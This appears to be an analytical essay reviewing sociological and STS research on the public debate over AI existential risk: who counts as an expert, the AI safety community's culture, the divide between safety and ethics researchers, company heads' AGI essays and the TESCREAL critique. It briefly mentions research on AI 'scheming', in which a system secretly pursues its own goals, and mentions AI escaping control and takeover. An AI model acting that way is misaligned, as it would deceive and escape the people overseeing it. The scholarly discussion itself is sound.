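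A mention can also be dropped from a later text or have little effect on policy. In May 2016 a draft report for the European Parliament on robots and civil law warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and put human survival in doubt. The resolution Parliament adopted in February 2017 kept only a remark that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. In October 2016 a White House report took up the same worry and concluded that it should have little effect on current policy. An analyst who counted mentions would count the White House report as evidence of influence, even though it set the warning aside. Committee minutes, successive drafts and interviews with the clerks who wrote them would be better evidence of influence than dates.

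Hawking and Musk were also repeating a much older warning. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in 1960 that as machines grew more capable, the catastrophe of their dominance "comes nearer and nearer". Hawking and Musk made the idea famous, which may have been enough to bring it before a parliament.

Galanos recommended bringing AI experts into policymaking and examining the networks that connect prominent individuals with institutes that study future risks. The second recommendation still looks sound, because Hawking and Musk both sat on advisory boards of the Future of Life Institute and of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A minister who heard the same warning from Musk and from one of these institutes was not hearing two independent opinions.

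### When the AI researchers joined in

In May 2023 Hinton left Google and began to warn the public about the technology he had helped to invent. He and Bengio signed the extinction statement that month. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and a paper with 22 authors added to the warnings in September. Hinton and Bengio have as much contributory expertise in neural networks as anyone. Critics can therefore no longer dismiss the alarm because it comes from outsiders such as a cosmologist and a car maker, even if they could in 2018.

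Part of Galanos's argument still holds after this change. A forecast of human extinction depends on how companies behave under competition, how armies and governments would respond, and whether people would notice trouble in time, as well as on how neural networks are trained. Hinton has special training only in the last of these, so he too is treated as an authority outside his field, though not as far outside it as Hawking was. The same is true of LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has told the public not to worry. Someone who discounts Hinton's pessimism on these grounds has to discount LeCun's optimism as well.

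The employees have worked with unreleased models, so unlike outsiders, they can report how those models behave and whether managers skimped on testing. This makes them good witnesses to what happens inside their companies, but it less obviously qualifies them to judge humanity's future. AI companies also employ lawyers and salespeople, so the number of signatures does not show how many signatories build models. Many staff hold shares in their employers and could lose money by calling for restraint, which makes their call more credible.

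AI experts are now largely included in the debate, as Galanos recommended, and they disagree with each other. On Collins's account of controversies, this disagreement is to be expected, because the experts at the centre of a dispute know best how uncertain the evidence is.

Galanos's later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, gives a history that complicates the original argument. AI research had two camps. The symbolic camp, which programmed explicit rules and logic, had lived through "AI winters", when inflated promises led to funding cuts, and often criticised talk of existential risk. The connectionists, who worked on neural networks, had for years avoided the label "AI" because they feared unrealistic expectations. They took the label back when their methods began to succeed, and Galanos considers Hinton's return to it instrumental in making "AI" mean neural networks.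 By this account, who counts as an AI expert is a result of the struggle within the field. A newspaper looking for an AI expert in 1995 might well have passed over Hinton for someone who wrote logical rules. The 2019 argument needs a stable line between those who know about AI and those who don't, but in this later history the line moves as the meaning of "AI" changes.

### Three sides, of which the public hears two

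In *Hail to the doomers*, presented at an STS conference in Amsterdam in July 2024, the Canadian sociologist Jonathan Roberge argued that the dispute has three sides, although news reports often present only two, people who fear AI and people who don't. He takes Bengio to represent the first side, which holds that humanity may lose control of its machines, and describes Bengio's position as an attempt to rethink social engineering. LeCun represents the second, and has called predictions of doom both political and preposterous.

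Roberge calls the third side the "DAIR-Parrot community". DAIR is the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after she and Google parted in a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). That paper, which she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others, argued that language models stitch together plausible text without understanding it and reproduce the prejudices in their training data. Roberge says that short-term bias, which others often describe as this group's concern, is only one part of its broader criticism of who controls AI today. Bengio and LeCun argue instead over whether people can control machines.

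Roberge claims that this third position is rarely able to shape the worldwide conversation because of its subtlety. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* that criticism of the existential-risk case appears particularly in popular media, and they name Gebru among the critics. Reporters do quote her, but Roberge's claim is about who chooses an article's subject, which is different from being quoted as the dissenting voice in an article about extinction.

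Roberge's explanation is weaker. "Stochastic parrot" is a catchy phrase, and journalists readily repeated it. Money is at least as plausible a reason. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, in the magazine Transformer, reports that the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on what it calls transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Roberge also breaks the symmetry rule when he attributes the third side's obscurity to the merits of its view, which he calls "sociologically accurate".

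Some researchers do not appear in the public dispute. Chartier-Edwards, Roberge and Grenier organised the panel at which Roberge spoke, and it included results from 20 interviews with Canadian AI researchers. The interviewers came across what they call a "shadow controversy" without looking for it. Researchers in laboratories outside the main funding circuits complained that they could not get the specialised chips that large models require, and that excitement about these models had lowered the standing of basic research and small experiments. They accused industry of acting as a gatekeeper by hoarding chips. These researchers have full contributory expertise, but their grievance is about who can still do research, which is of little use to either side in an argument over extinction.

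### Fieldwork inside the safety community

While Galanos worked from public statements, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community at four sites in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They asked how the community forms, keeps going, and produces people who believe in the danger and work on it. They describe it as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Its members draw on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, and on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions.

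The first is online community-building, through forums and career advice. The introduction describes a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, decides AI is the most useful thing to work on and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described the career site 80,000 Hours, which ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. The site had presented AI safety as a neglected problem, and listed jobs at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to help prevent catastrophe. Ahmed said AI safety had since received so much money that it was no longer neglected.

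Much of the discussion takes place on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. *From paperclips to bombs*, a study of how its members discuss AI risk, explains how the forum filters what they read. Moderators review every newcomer's first contribution by hand. Members then vote posts up or down, and some members' votes count for more. This system can keep out lazy writing, but it also gives established members more say over which arguments newcomers see first.

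The second site is forecasting platforms, where participants assign probabilities to questions such as when AGI will arrive. The platform combines their answers into one figure that others can cite. The third site is research papers, many of which members post on forums without peer review. Ahmed said people build on each other's posts very quickly because they feel the matter is urgent.

The fourth site is prize competitions. In a 2022 contest, the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, published its own probabilities for AI catastrophe and offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change them substantially. The contest invited disagreement, which counts against the idea that the community listens only to its own members. But critics had to argue in the funder's terms, so anyone who thought it was wrong to ask for a probability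 of catastrophe had little to submit. The fund closed within months, when FTX went bankrupt, and Ahmed and colleagues report that the community carried on without it.

They conclude that the four sites support one another, and that members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations take the community's ideas with them. The team began in 2022 by looking at who had received money from the Future Fund. This is a sensible way to find a network, but it tends to find the people its donors liked. The study also leaves out comparable communities by design. Researchers on algorithmic discrimination also have reading lists, foundations and favourite conferences, so a study of AI safety alone cannot show that the field depends on such things more than others do. On the podcast, Ahmed came close to granting this. She said that when people ask her whether the community is distorting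 think tanks and polls, she answers no, because it uses them as they were designed to be used.

Ahmed is a critic of the field. She has worked at the AI Now Institute, which is known for criticising technology companies, and she wants leading figures in AI safety to say publicly what society stands to lose if they are wrong. This makes her favourable account of the people she interviewed more convincing. She found most of them "very earnest". Many did not call themselves effective altruists, and some seemed to want above all a place to discuss their worries without stigma. This is evidence against the theory that warnings of extinction are only advertising, at least among ordinary members, but it does not explain why company heads repeat those warnings.

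The anthropologist Spencer Kaplan has studied some of the same people more closely. *Encoding the Future* (Kaplan 2024) set out a plan for fieldwork among AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, to find out how they deal with the effects of their work on society. According to NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge, where he has been a visiting scholar, his dissertation centres on the puzzle that these researchers build some of the world's most capable systems, yet often describe them as beyond comprehension and control. Kaplan examines how they study their models with techniques from the human sciences and manage them with techniques that employers use on workers.

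That observation helps to explain why builders can be sincere when they warn about what they build. Kaplan's researchers seem to regard not understanding their own product as an ordinary part of the job, where most engineers would see it as a failure. It also gives them a reason to keep studying the model. Interviewed for TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, Kaplan said that people in the Bay Area safety scene agree that generative AI offers both "incredible promise and incredible peril", but disagree widely about how likely a hostile takeover is. He said he had never heard anyone in AI safety call themselves a doomer.

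An ethnographer can learn such things because people talk differently among colleagues than on stage. But Kaplan has published few findings so far, and one region's researchers may not resemble those in London or Beijing. His work can correct an oversimplified picture of these researchers, but it does not establish how common each belief is.

### How safety and ethics researchers keep apart

People use "doomer" and several other words to distinguish one group from another. Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, told TechTarget that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, use "doomer" to dismiss anyone worried about risk. Jesse McCrosky, a data scientist at Mozilla, told the same reporter that AI ethics is about social justice and already marginalised communities, while AI safety is more about "science fiction scenarios". Safety advocates also separated the two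 fields when they argued that everybody worked on ethics and nobody on extinction. Ahmed thinks it makes little sense to set ethics against safety, because many people who study AI and labour or policing don't call their work AI ethics either.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the separation. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. They searched the papers for 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, then used a language model to check whether each match was relevant. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety terms and counted as pure safety, 2,959 contained only ethics terms and counted as pure ethics,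 and 609 contained both and counted as mixed.

The researchers then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking those who had written together. Of these links, 83.1% joined authors in the same category. Contact between the two groups also ran through few people, with the best-connected 1% of authors lying on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. A safety researcher could reach an ethics researcher within five co-authorship links in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% when the team shuffled the category labels at random.

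Roytburg and Miller's numbers support a real division between AI safety and AI ethics, but a milder one than they describe. They call the links between the fields extremely fragile because removing the 100 best-connected authors eliminates the paths through the top 1% of authors, but the same thing happened in their randomised networks. Even before any removals, shuffling the labels gave the top 1% 52.9% of the paths, not far below the observed 58%. Most of that concentration arises because a few people in any field write with many others. Of the 4,564 authors, 2,328 counted as mixed, slightly more than the pure safety and pure ethics authors combined. The label is generous, since a single ethics term in one safety paper is enough to make its author mixed, but the figure is hard to reconcile with two isolated groups.

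Definitions also affect how far apart the fields look. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that safety research was largely about the faults of existing systems. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. They argue that equating safety with existential risk shuts out researchers who reject that concern, misleads the public and makes sceptics resist useful precautions. Their search terms favoured this result because they included every variant of "robust", a standard word in the engineering of ordinary classifiers. The review also left out LessWrong and similar forums, where Ahmed and her colleagues found much of the community's discussion. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a definition under which AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.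 Most AI ethics would then count as AI safety.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguished four ways safety and ethics researchers deal with each other, which *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) lists as radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who trace the pursuit of AGI to eugenics, are confrontational. A safety researcher who never reads work on discrimination is disengaged. Coexistence occurs when a conference invites both communities but puts them in separate sessions, which Roytburg and Miller noticed even at a conference founded to bring them together. Critical bridging means working together without giving up the criticism, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want more of it. A co-authorship network does not show whether researchers are confronting or ignoring each other,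 because neither produces a joint paper.

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, interviewed 17, and found a further reason for the distance between the two communities. Nearly all valued studies of people, such as experiments and interviews, as evidence of harm, but technical researchers tended to value them less and collaborated less across disciplines. Several technical researchers criticised their own field's habit of reducing harm to a single score. The disagreement is thus partly about evidence, and would persist even if everyone agreed on which dangers to prioritise. The survey drew mainly on people who had attended a conference for both communities, so it probably missed those who avoid each other most.

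### The charge of insularity and the replies to it

Critics accuse the AI safety community of talking mainly to itself. Transformer describes researchers in a few neighbourhoods of London and the Bay Area who share donors, offices, friends and sometimes homes, and who publish on forums where insiders decide who may post. It quotes a group of scientists who fear that research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, may repeat the mistakes of 1970s researchers who were eager to find language in apes and overestimated the apes' abilities.

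Safety researchers give several reasons for working this way. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the models have changed. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, says that hiring someone he knows saves him the work of vetting a stranger. Others say that peer review in computer science has become unreliable, with overworked reviewers handing papers to chatbots. According to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, most academics regarded the field as very fringe until recently, and people whom universities did not take seriously had to build their own institutions.

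The historical defence is strong for the years before 2023 but weaker since, because safety has become a popular subject in computer science departments. The argument from speed is partly circular. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explains that somebody who expects AGI within two years may think there is no time to write papers. But that forecast is one of the claims outside reviewers would want to examine, so a researcher who skips review because time is short is assuming the forecast is right.

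Some of the sharpest criticism of the AI safety field comes from people within it. In a 2023 LessWrong post, Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were busy and nobody wanted to. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people in the field a standard list of questions. They said their community's mistakes included insularity and a lack of independent thought.

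Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined a pilot sample of ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations seriously. With so few papers, the true share with outside checks could be as high as 28%, and one person did all the coding. Navaie did not apply the same test to papers on AI ethics or ordinary machine learning, where replication may be just as rare.

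## Close readings of manifestos and company essays about AGI

Ahmed's interviews did not settle why company heads repeat warnings of extinction. Several scholars have looked for answers in what company heads, investors and campaigners publish. They ask whom a writer means by "we", what the writer takes for granted, and what the text leaves out. Readers can check these interpretations against the original texts, which only partly support some of them.

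### Three manifestos compared

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts on four dimensions, choosing one text to represent each of three groups. They chose MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) for people who warn of existential risk, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the Californian venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for accelerationists, and the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of Gebru's institute, DAIR, for critical scholars.

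| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired future | Humanity survives, and AI helps people only if its goals match theirs | Growth without limit, perhaps beyond Earth | Technology serves marginalised communities, which can refuse harmful systems |
| Diagnosis of the present | Laboratories and researchers do not take the danger seriously | Regulators and pessimists hold back the people who build things | Markets and elite institutions steer research and deepen inequality |
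| Science and technology | Capable of great progress, but AI may take research out of human hands | The answer to every material problem | Always political, and sometimes the right choice is not to build |
| Human agency | States can still halt development, but time is short | Entrepreneurs create progress and planners obstruct it | Communities can redirect research if they organise |

The three differ most over who should decide. MIRI favours governments acting together, Andreessen favours entrepreneurs, and DAIR favours the communities that a technology affects. This disagreement is separate from the one about danger, since someone could share MIRI's fear of superintelligence and still want affected communities to have more say than governments.

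Oldenburg and Papyshev also accuse DAIR of treating the future as predetermined, because it claims that AI will entrench inequality unless communities resist. But a call to resist, like MIRI's proposed off switch, makes sense only if the outcome can still change. Even Andreessen, who presents free markets as the only road to prosperity, writes as though regulators could block it. A better criticism is that each text allows for only one remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev also report that some critical scholars see reform as futile, but they credit critical scholarship with informing the European Union's AI Act. DAIR's text itself proposes reforms, such as paying community members who take part in research.

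Reading one text per group cannot show how typical that text is. Oldenburg and Papyshev picked prominent organisations, but chose a single investor, Andreessen, for the accelerationists because that movement has few formal organisations. They call the result a snapshot. Some of the contrast in the table may also come from comparing different kinds of text. MIRI and Andreessen wrote manifestos about the fate of civilisation, while the passages quoted from DAIR are mostly about how to do research.

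### How a forecast becomes a claim to authority

Barkett compares two essays that company heads posted on their personal websites in the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000). Barkett treats them as performances because their force depends on who is speaking. The same predictions from an anonymous blogger would have attracted little notice. Barkett also calls them examples of a "vanguard vision", in which the people closest to a technology describe a future and thereby claim the right to say what is possible and desirable.

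He finds four rhetorical operations in both essays. In "self-exemption", a writer rejects the role of prophet and then adopts it. Amodei complains of company heads who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts a doubled human lifespan and the lasting triumph of liberal democracy. "Teleological naturalization" presents AGI as the next stage of history. "Qualified acknowledgment" concedes a risk and moves on. Altman, for example, admits that the story will not be entirely positive but says the upside is "so tremendous" that we must find a way through. "Implicit indispensability" describes a future that only companies like the writer's could deliver, without mentioning investors, revenue or competitors.

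The best example is Altman's passage about computer chips. After thousands of years of discovery, he writes, "we have figured out how to melt sand, add some impurities" and turn it into chips that can run AI. The "we" is all of humanity over all of history. Altman starts so far back that the particular companies and investors behind today's models disappear from the story. He then suggests that this may be "the most consequential fact about all of history so far". Calling it a fact leaves little room to ask who made the decisions behind it and whether they were good ones. Barkett concludes that Altman has presented a series of commercial choices as something nobody chose and nobody could reasonably oppose.

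Altman sums up how this happened in three words, "deep learning worked". Barkett calls this a passive construction that hides the people responsible. The verb is active, but the sentence does leave those people out. In his next sentence, which Barkett does not quote, Altman writes that deep learning got predictably better with scale and that "we dedicated increasing resources to it". This "we" can hardly mean humanity, since only a few companies and their backers were paying. By mentioning them, the sentence weakens the claim that Altman removes all trace of choice, but it supports another of Barkett's observations, that "we" shifts between humanity and the company without warning.

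Later in the essay Altman warns that if we don't build enough infrastructure, AI will be scarce, nations will fight over it and mostly the rich will use it. Here his forecast becomes a request for chips and energy, which OpenAI needed. If AGI is humanity's next stage and the company knows what AGI requires, its supply problem is everyone's problem. Altman does describe an alternative future, although Barkett says such essays leave alternatives out. But that future is bad because too little was spent, so it strengthens the case for giving the company what it wants.

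Barkett proposes a good test for whether Amodei is only hedging, as any careful writer would. If he is, his admissions should narrow the claims that follow. Barkett thinks they do not, and quotes Amodei as open to the idea of 1,000 years of medical progress in five to ten years. But the quotation stops before Amodei says he is "very skeptical" of getting a century's progress in one year, because experiments take time however clever the experimenter. That limit narrows his forecast, so by Barkett's test some of the caution is ordinary hedging.

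Barkett argues that two competitors had good reason to present different visions, so the similarity must partly reflect the position their companies share. He allows that imitation may have contributed. The two men also share a past, since Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI until 2020 and founded Anthropic with former colleagues. Two essays from such a small circle are weak evidence that a company's position compels its head to write this way, and Barkett suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* is a further difficulty for the argument, because it discusses slower development, a future that Barkett says such essays leave out.

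None of this shows whether Altman or Amodei is sincere. A company head could have written the same essay with or without believing it, and Barkett does not accuse Amodei of bad faith. He considers the view that the essays are signals to investors and regulators, but finds it incomplete because in writing them the two men help to create the role of steward of humanity's future, which they then appear to occupy. That role exists only if other people grant it, and Barkett did not study readers, so his analysis documents two attempts to claim authority but not whether they succeeded.

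### Deep hype and sociotechnical fictions

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) asks why excitement about AGI has lasted so much longer than excitement about a new product, which usually fades once people can buy it and find out what it does. He attributes this to "deep hype", a form of overpromising in which promoters promise that civilisation will be transformed at some undefined date, so hardly anyone can check the claim now.

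Belsunces Gonçalves analysed statements by promoters of AGI and found nine kinds of uncertainty. Four are about what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five are about its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Vagueness about meaning and money can be useful to a company. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI in their contract by a profit of at least $100 billion. Investors understand a target like that, but it doesn't measure whether a machine can think.

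Timing is the clearest case. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean 2030 or the late 2030s, so nobody can check his forecast for years. Other forecasts are more specific. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, and in June 2025 Hassabis gave a date of around 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves is therefore right about some of the promises, but forecasts that name a year can eventually be checked, provided people agree on what would count as AGI.

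Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promoters make up for the uncertainty about AGI with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined things presented with the authority of science so that audiences do not recognise them as fiction. Cinema audiences know that a thinking machine in a film is invented, but the same machine in a company's technical roadmap looks like a delayed product. ChatGPT made such fictions more believable, because a working chatbot seemed to prove that the rest would follow. In his account, uncertainty leaves room for fictions, which create excitement and so attract money. Venture capitalists accept this because they expect most of their bets to fail and a few to pay enormously.

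Hope and fear both feed this process. Hopeful claims offer investors a share in curing disease or ending scarcity. Frightening ones suggest to investors that the technology is powerful, and to governments that a rival may get it first. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that company heads who warn of catastrophe look like responsible guardians, and borrows the term "wishful worries" for imagined dangers that overshadow current ones. He points to OpenAI's funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025. Altman had by then been warning of disaster for a decade without scaring investors off. But the warnings may not have attracted the money, since OpenAI also had a popular product and growing revenue. Meta spent heavily on AI while its chief scientist ridiculed fears of extinction, so a company can raise and spend large sums without such warnings. Investors' internal memos would be better evidence of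 what persuaded them than public statements.

Belsunces Gonçalves also relies on an unnecessary premise. He writes that AGI works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", although elsewhere he treats its feasibility as disputed. If AGI turned out to be feasible, its promoters would have been early, and calling it a "fiction" would seem odd. Under the symmetry rule, he could have left the question of feasibility open.

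Belsunces Gonçalves's classification of people is less reliable than his list of uncertainties. He places Kurzweil with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hinton as "cyberlibertarians" who warn that AGI threatens human survival. Kurzweil has written about the dangers of new technology, but he is famous for looking forward to the merger of people and machines, and he declined to sign the pause letter. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI, describes the merger that Kurzweil helped to popularise as irreversible but benevolent. The label also fits the others poorly. Belsunces Gonçalves defines cyberlibertarians as free-market believers who see democratic governments as obstacles, yet Hinton wants governments to regulate AI and Yudkowsky wants them to stop it by international agreement.

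Belsunces Gonçalves also dates the pause letter six days after Altman's testimony to the US Senate on 16 May 2023, but it appeared almost eight weeks before. The testimony therefore cannhave prompted the letter, and the senators had time to hear about the proposed pause before they questioned Altman. These mistakes matter because he argues that the hopes and fears in AGI hype advance a single anti-democratic programme. Warnings may help companies raise money whatever the speaker intends, but people who ask states to halt AGI do not share a programme with investors who don't want the state to interfere.

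### AI as a political concept

Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, examined a larger collection of 31 English-language texts, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They classed 13 as the work of enthusiasts, 10 as the work of "catastrophists" and five as critical of both, while three presented several views. They chose prominent texts to represent positions they already knew about, so the totals do not measure how common each position was.

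Garibay-Petersen and colleagues took their main idea from the German historian Reinhart Koselleck, who studied words such as "republicanism" and "socialism". He called these mobilising concepts, because people used them to describe a future and to recruit others to bring it about. Such words raise expectations beyond anything people have yet experienced. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argue that "AI" now works the same way, and identify four themes in how commentators use it.

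The anthropological theme concerns what people are. Many commentators compare human and machine intelligence as if both lay on a single scale, and speak of "humanity" as if AI affected everybody equally. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues object that this hides who loses a job or faces discrimination, and makes it harder for those people to organise. Their objection is persuasive for work and policing, but weaker against the extinction statement, which they also cite, because extinction would happen to everyone.

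The agential theme concerns who acts. Commentators often describe AI as escaping control by itself, and people as able only to respond. Altman told the Senate that government and industry could manage the risks together, which cast his company as part of the response to a problem it was helping to create. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues borrow an example from the political theorist Lucia Rafanelli to show what such descriptions leave out. When a sexist AI system rejects a woman's job application, she is subject to the power of the people who wrote the program and of those who decided to use it, and a complaint against "the AI" would overlook both groups.

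The economic theme divides the two main camps. Enthusiasts treat free competition as the natural way to develop AI. Catastrophists accept regulation but want it to focus on preventing extinction, and they neglect questions such as how AI will affect workers. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues illustrate how extravagant the claims can get by quoting Musk as telling the British prime minister Rishi Sunak in November 2023 that AI is "the most destructive force in history". Press reports of the event quote him as saying "disruptive", a business cliché and a much milder claim. The error does not invalidate their analysis of 31 texts, but it matters because their method depends on exact wording.

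Garibay-Petersen and colleagues consider the temporal theme the most at odds with democracy. Enthusiasts and catastrophists agree that AI is accelerating towards a known destination and that somebody must act at once. Elections, hearings and public debate are slow, so the researchers fear that talk of an emergency will let those who claim to understand it, usually the companies, make the decisions. They note that critics of the pause letter also wrote that it was "time to act", though against exploitation by AI companies. Their argument applies more to Andreessen's wish to go faster than to the pause letter, because the letter was urgent in tone but a pause would have given slow institutions more time.

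Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also compared the commentators' claims with technical research, but this part of the article is now dated because it relies mostly on studies of GPT-4 and other systems from 2023 and 2024. For example, they cite a 2024 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen to show that GPT-4 had not passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In 2025 the same researchers reported that a newer model had passed a version of it. They also say that a chatbot forgets every interaction when the conversation ends, but by 2025 ChatGPT could draw on earlier chats. The political criticism does not depend on these limits. A rejected job applicant needs someone to hold responsible however capable the program is, and Garibay-Petersen and colleagues say explicitly that better AI would not necessarily solve this problem.

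### The TESCREAL argument and its critics

Gebru and Torres trace these visions of the future further back. In a 2024 paper, they asked why so many people are trying to build AGI and found the answer in seven overlapping movements, which they call TESCREAL after the initials. Transhumanists want to enhance human bodies and minds with technology. Three other movements developed this hope in different ways. Extropians look forward to greatly extended lives, singularitarians to a sudden leap in machine intelligence, and cosmists to a future in space. The remaining three are the rationalist community around Yudkowsky's writings, effective altruism and longtermism.

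According to DAIR's web page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which introduces a paper by Gebru and Torres, the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. Eugenicists tried to improve the human population by influencing who had children, and in the twentieth century many American states sterilised people by force. Gebru and Torres argue that the movement's prejudices persist among people who build AGI, and that talk of benefiting humanity helps companies avoid accountability. They also argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a system that has no defined purpose, and they want researchers to build tools for specific tasks.

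The point about testing does not depend on the history. An engineer can test a bridge against the loads it will carry, but AGI is supposed to do anything, so there is no defined set of uses to test it against. Companies partly get round this by testing general models for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, but these tests cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

Transhumanism does have historical ties to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* replies that condemning a belief for its origins is the genetic fallacy. The blogger writes that the same reasoning would make anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather a eugenicist too. The post is right that a belief's origins don't determine whether it is true. Huxley's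 politics, for example, don't affect the soundness of Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent machine would be hard to control.

However, Gebru and Torres are also trying to explain why people want AGI, and the origin of a belief can be relevant evidence for that. They need to show that the old values survived. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks provides some evidence. It lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that humanity might become less intelligent because intellectually gifted people have fewer children. This is a eugenicist's worry in one of the founding texts on existential risk, but Bostrom added that evolution is too slow for it to matter before other developments overtake it. The idea had survived, but his case for worrying about AI did not rest on it.

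Critics also doubt that the seven movements belong together. *Against TESCREALISM* argues that shared members are not a good enough reason to criticise several movements as one, and Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. Two early uses of the label suggest the doubt is reasonable. People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) quotes a tweet in which Gebru said that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, because he had written about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, reports that Andreessen for a time described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList", perhaps as a joke. Bengio wants strict regulation of advanced AI and Andreessen wants almost none, so we cannot infer from the label what either will ask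 a government to do.

Gebru and Torres can answer that they are describing what drives the race to AGI, and that people in the same movement often disagree about policy. Globaia, an organisation that published a digest of their paper, adds that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone associated with them holds all the views. This qualification is fairer to individuals but makes the claim harder to test. To show that an ideology drives people who are unaware of it, researchers would have to trace how it reaches them, through funders, reading lists or job advertisements. Ahmed and her colleagues did some of this for effective altruism and longtermism, and the case for cosmism would need similar evidence.

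Grba concentrates on three beliefs that these movements hold now: transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing overall. He points out that Bostrom defines existential risk to include any failure to reach technological maturity. A fair and sustainable society that stopped making major technological advances would then belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Many people would find that hard to accept, even without knowing the history of these beliefs.

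Some effective altruists take this kind of criticism seriously. In a discussion of the essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism and the Attack on TESCREAL* on their forum, one commenter complained that Torres and Gebru sometimes say false or misleading things about the movement. But the commenter also thought that theories giving great weight to possible future people have a real problem, because they seem to justify atrocities in hypothetical cases and, in the real world, risks that the public would not accept. Companies that justify building AGI by its benefits to future generations face the same problem, since people alive today would bear the risk.

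## Reviews of the academic case for AI catastrophe

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on the case that AI could cause a catastrophe, and finds many bold claims with little support. Such papers should be more careful than essays by company heads and campaigners, who write to persuade. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, and their review draws on technology assessment, a field close to STS that examines how new technologies may affect society. They conclude that policymakers need not give AI catastrophe priority.

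### How 233 records became 81 papers

On 27 September 2024 Bareis and colleagues searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic journals. Their search terms paired AI with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", and included phrases such as "rogue AI". Scopus returned 159 records and Web of Science returned 74, and removing 45 duplicates left 188. The team read the abstracts and kept the 110 papers that were in English and mainly about existential risk, then dropped 29 of these after reading the full texts. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81, using a shared coding sheet.

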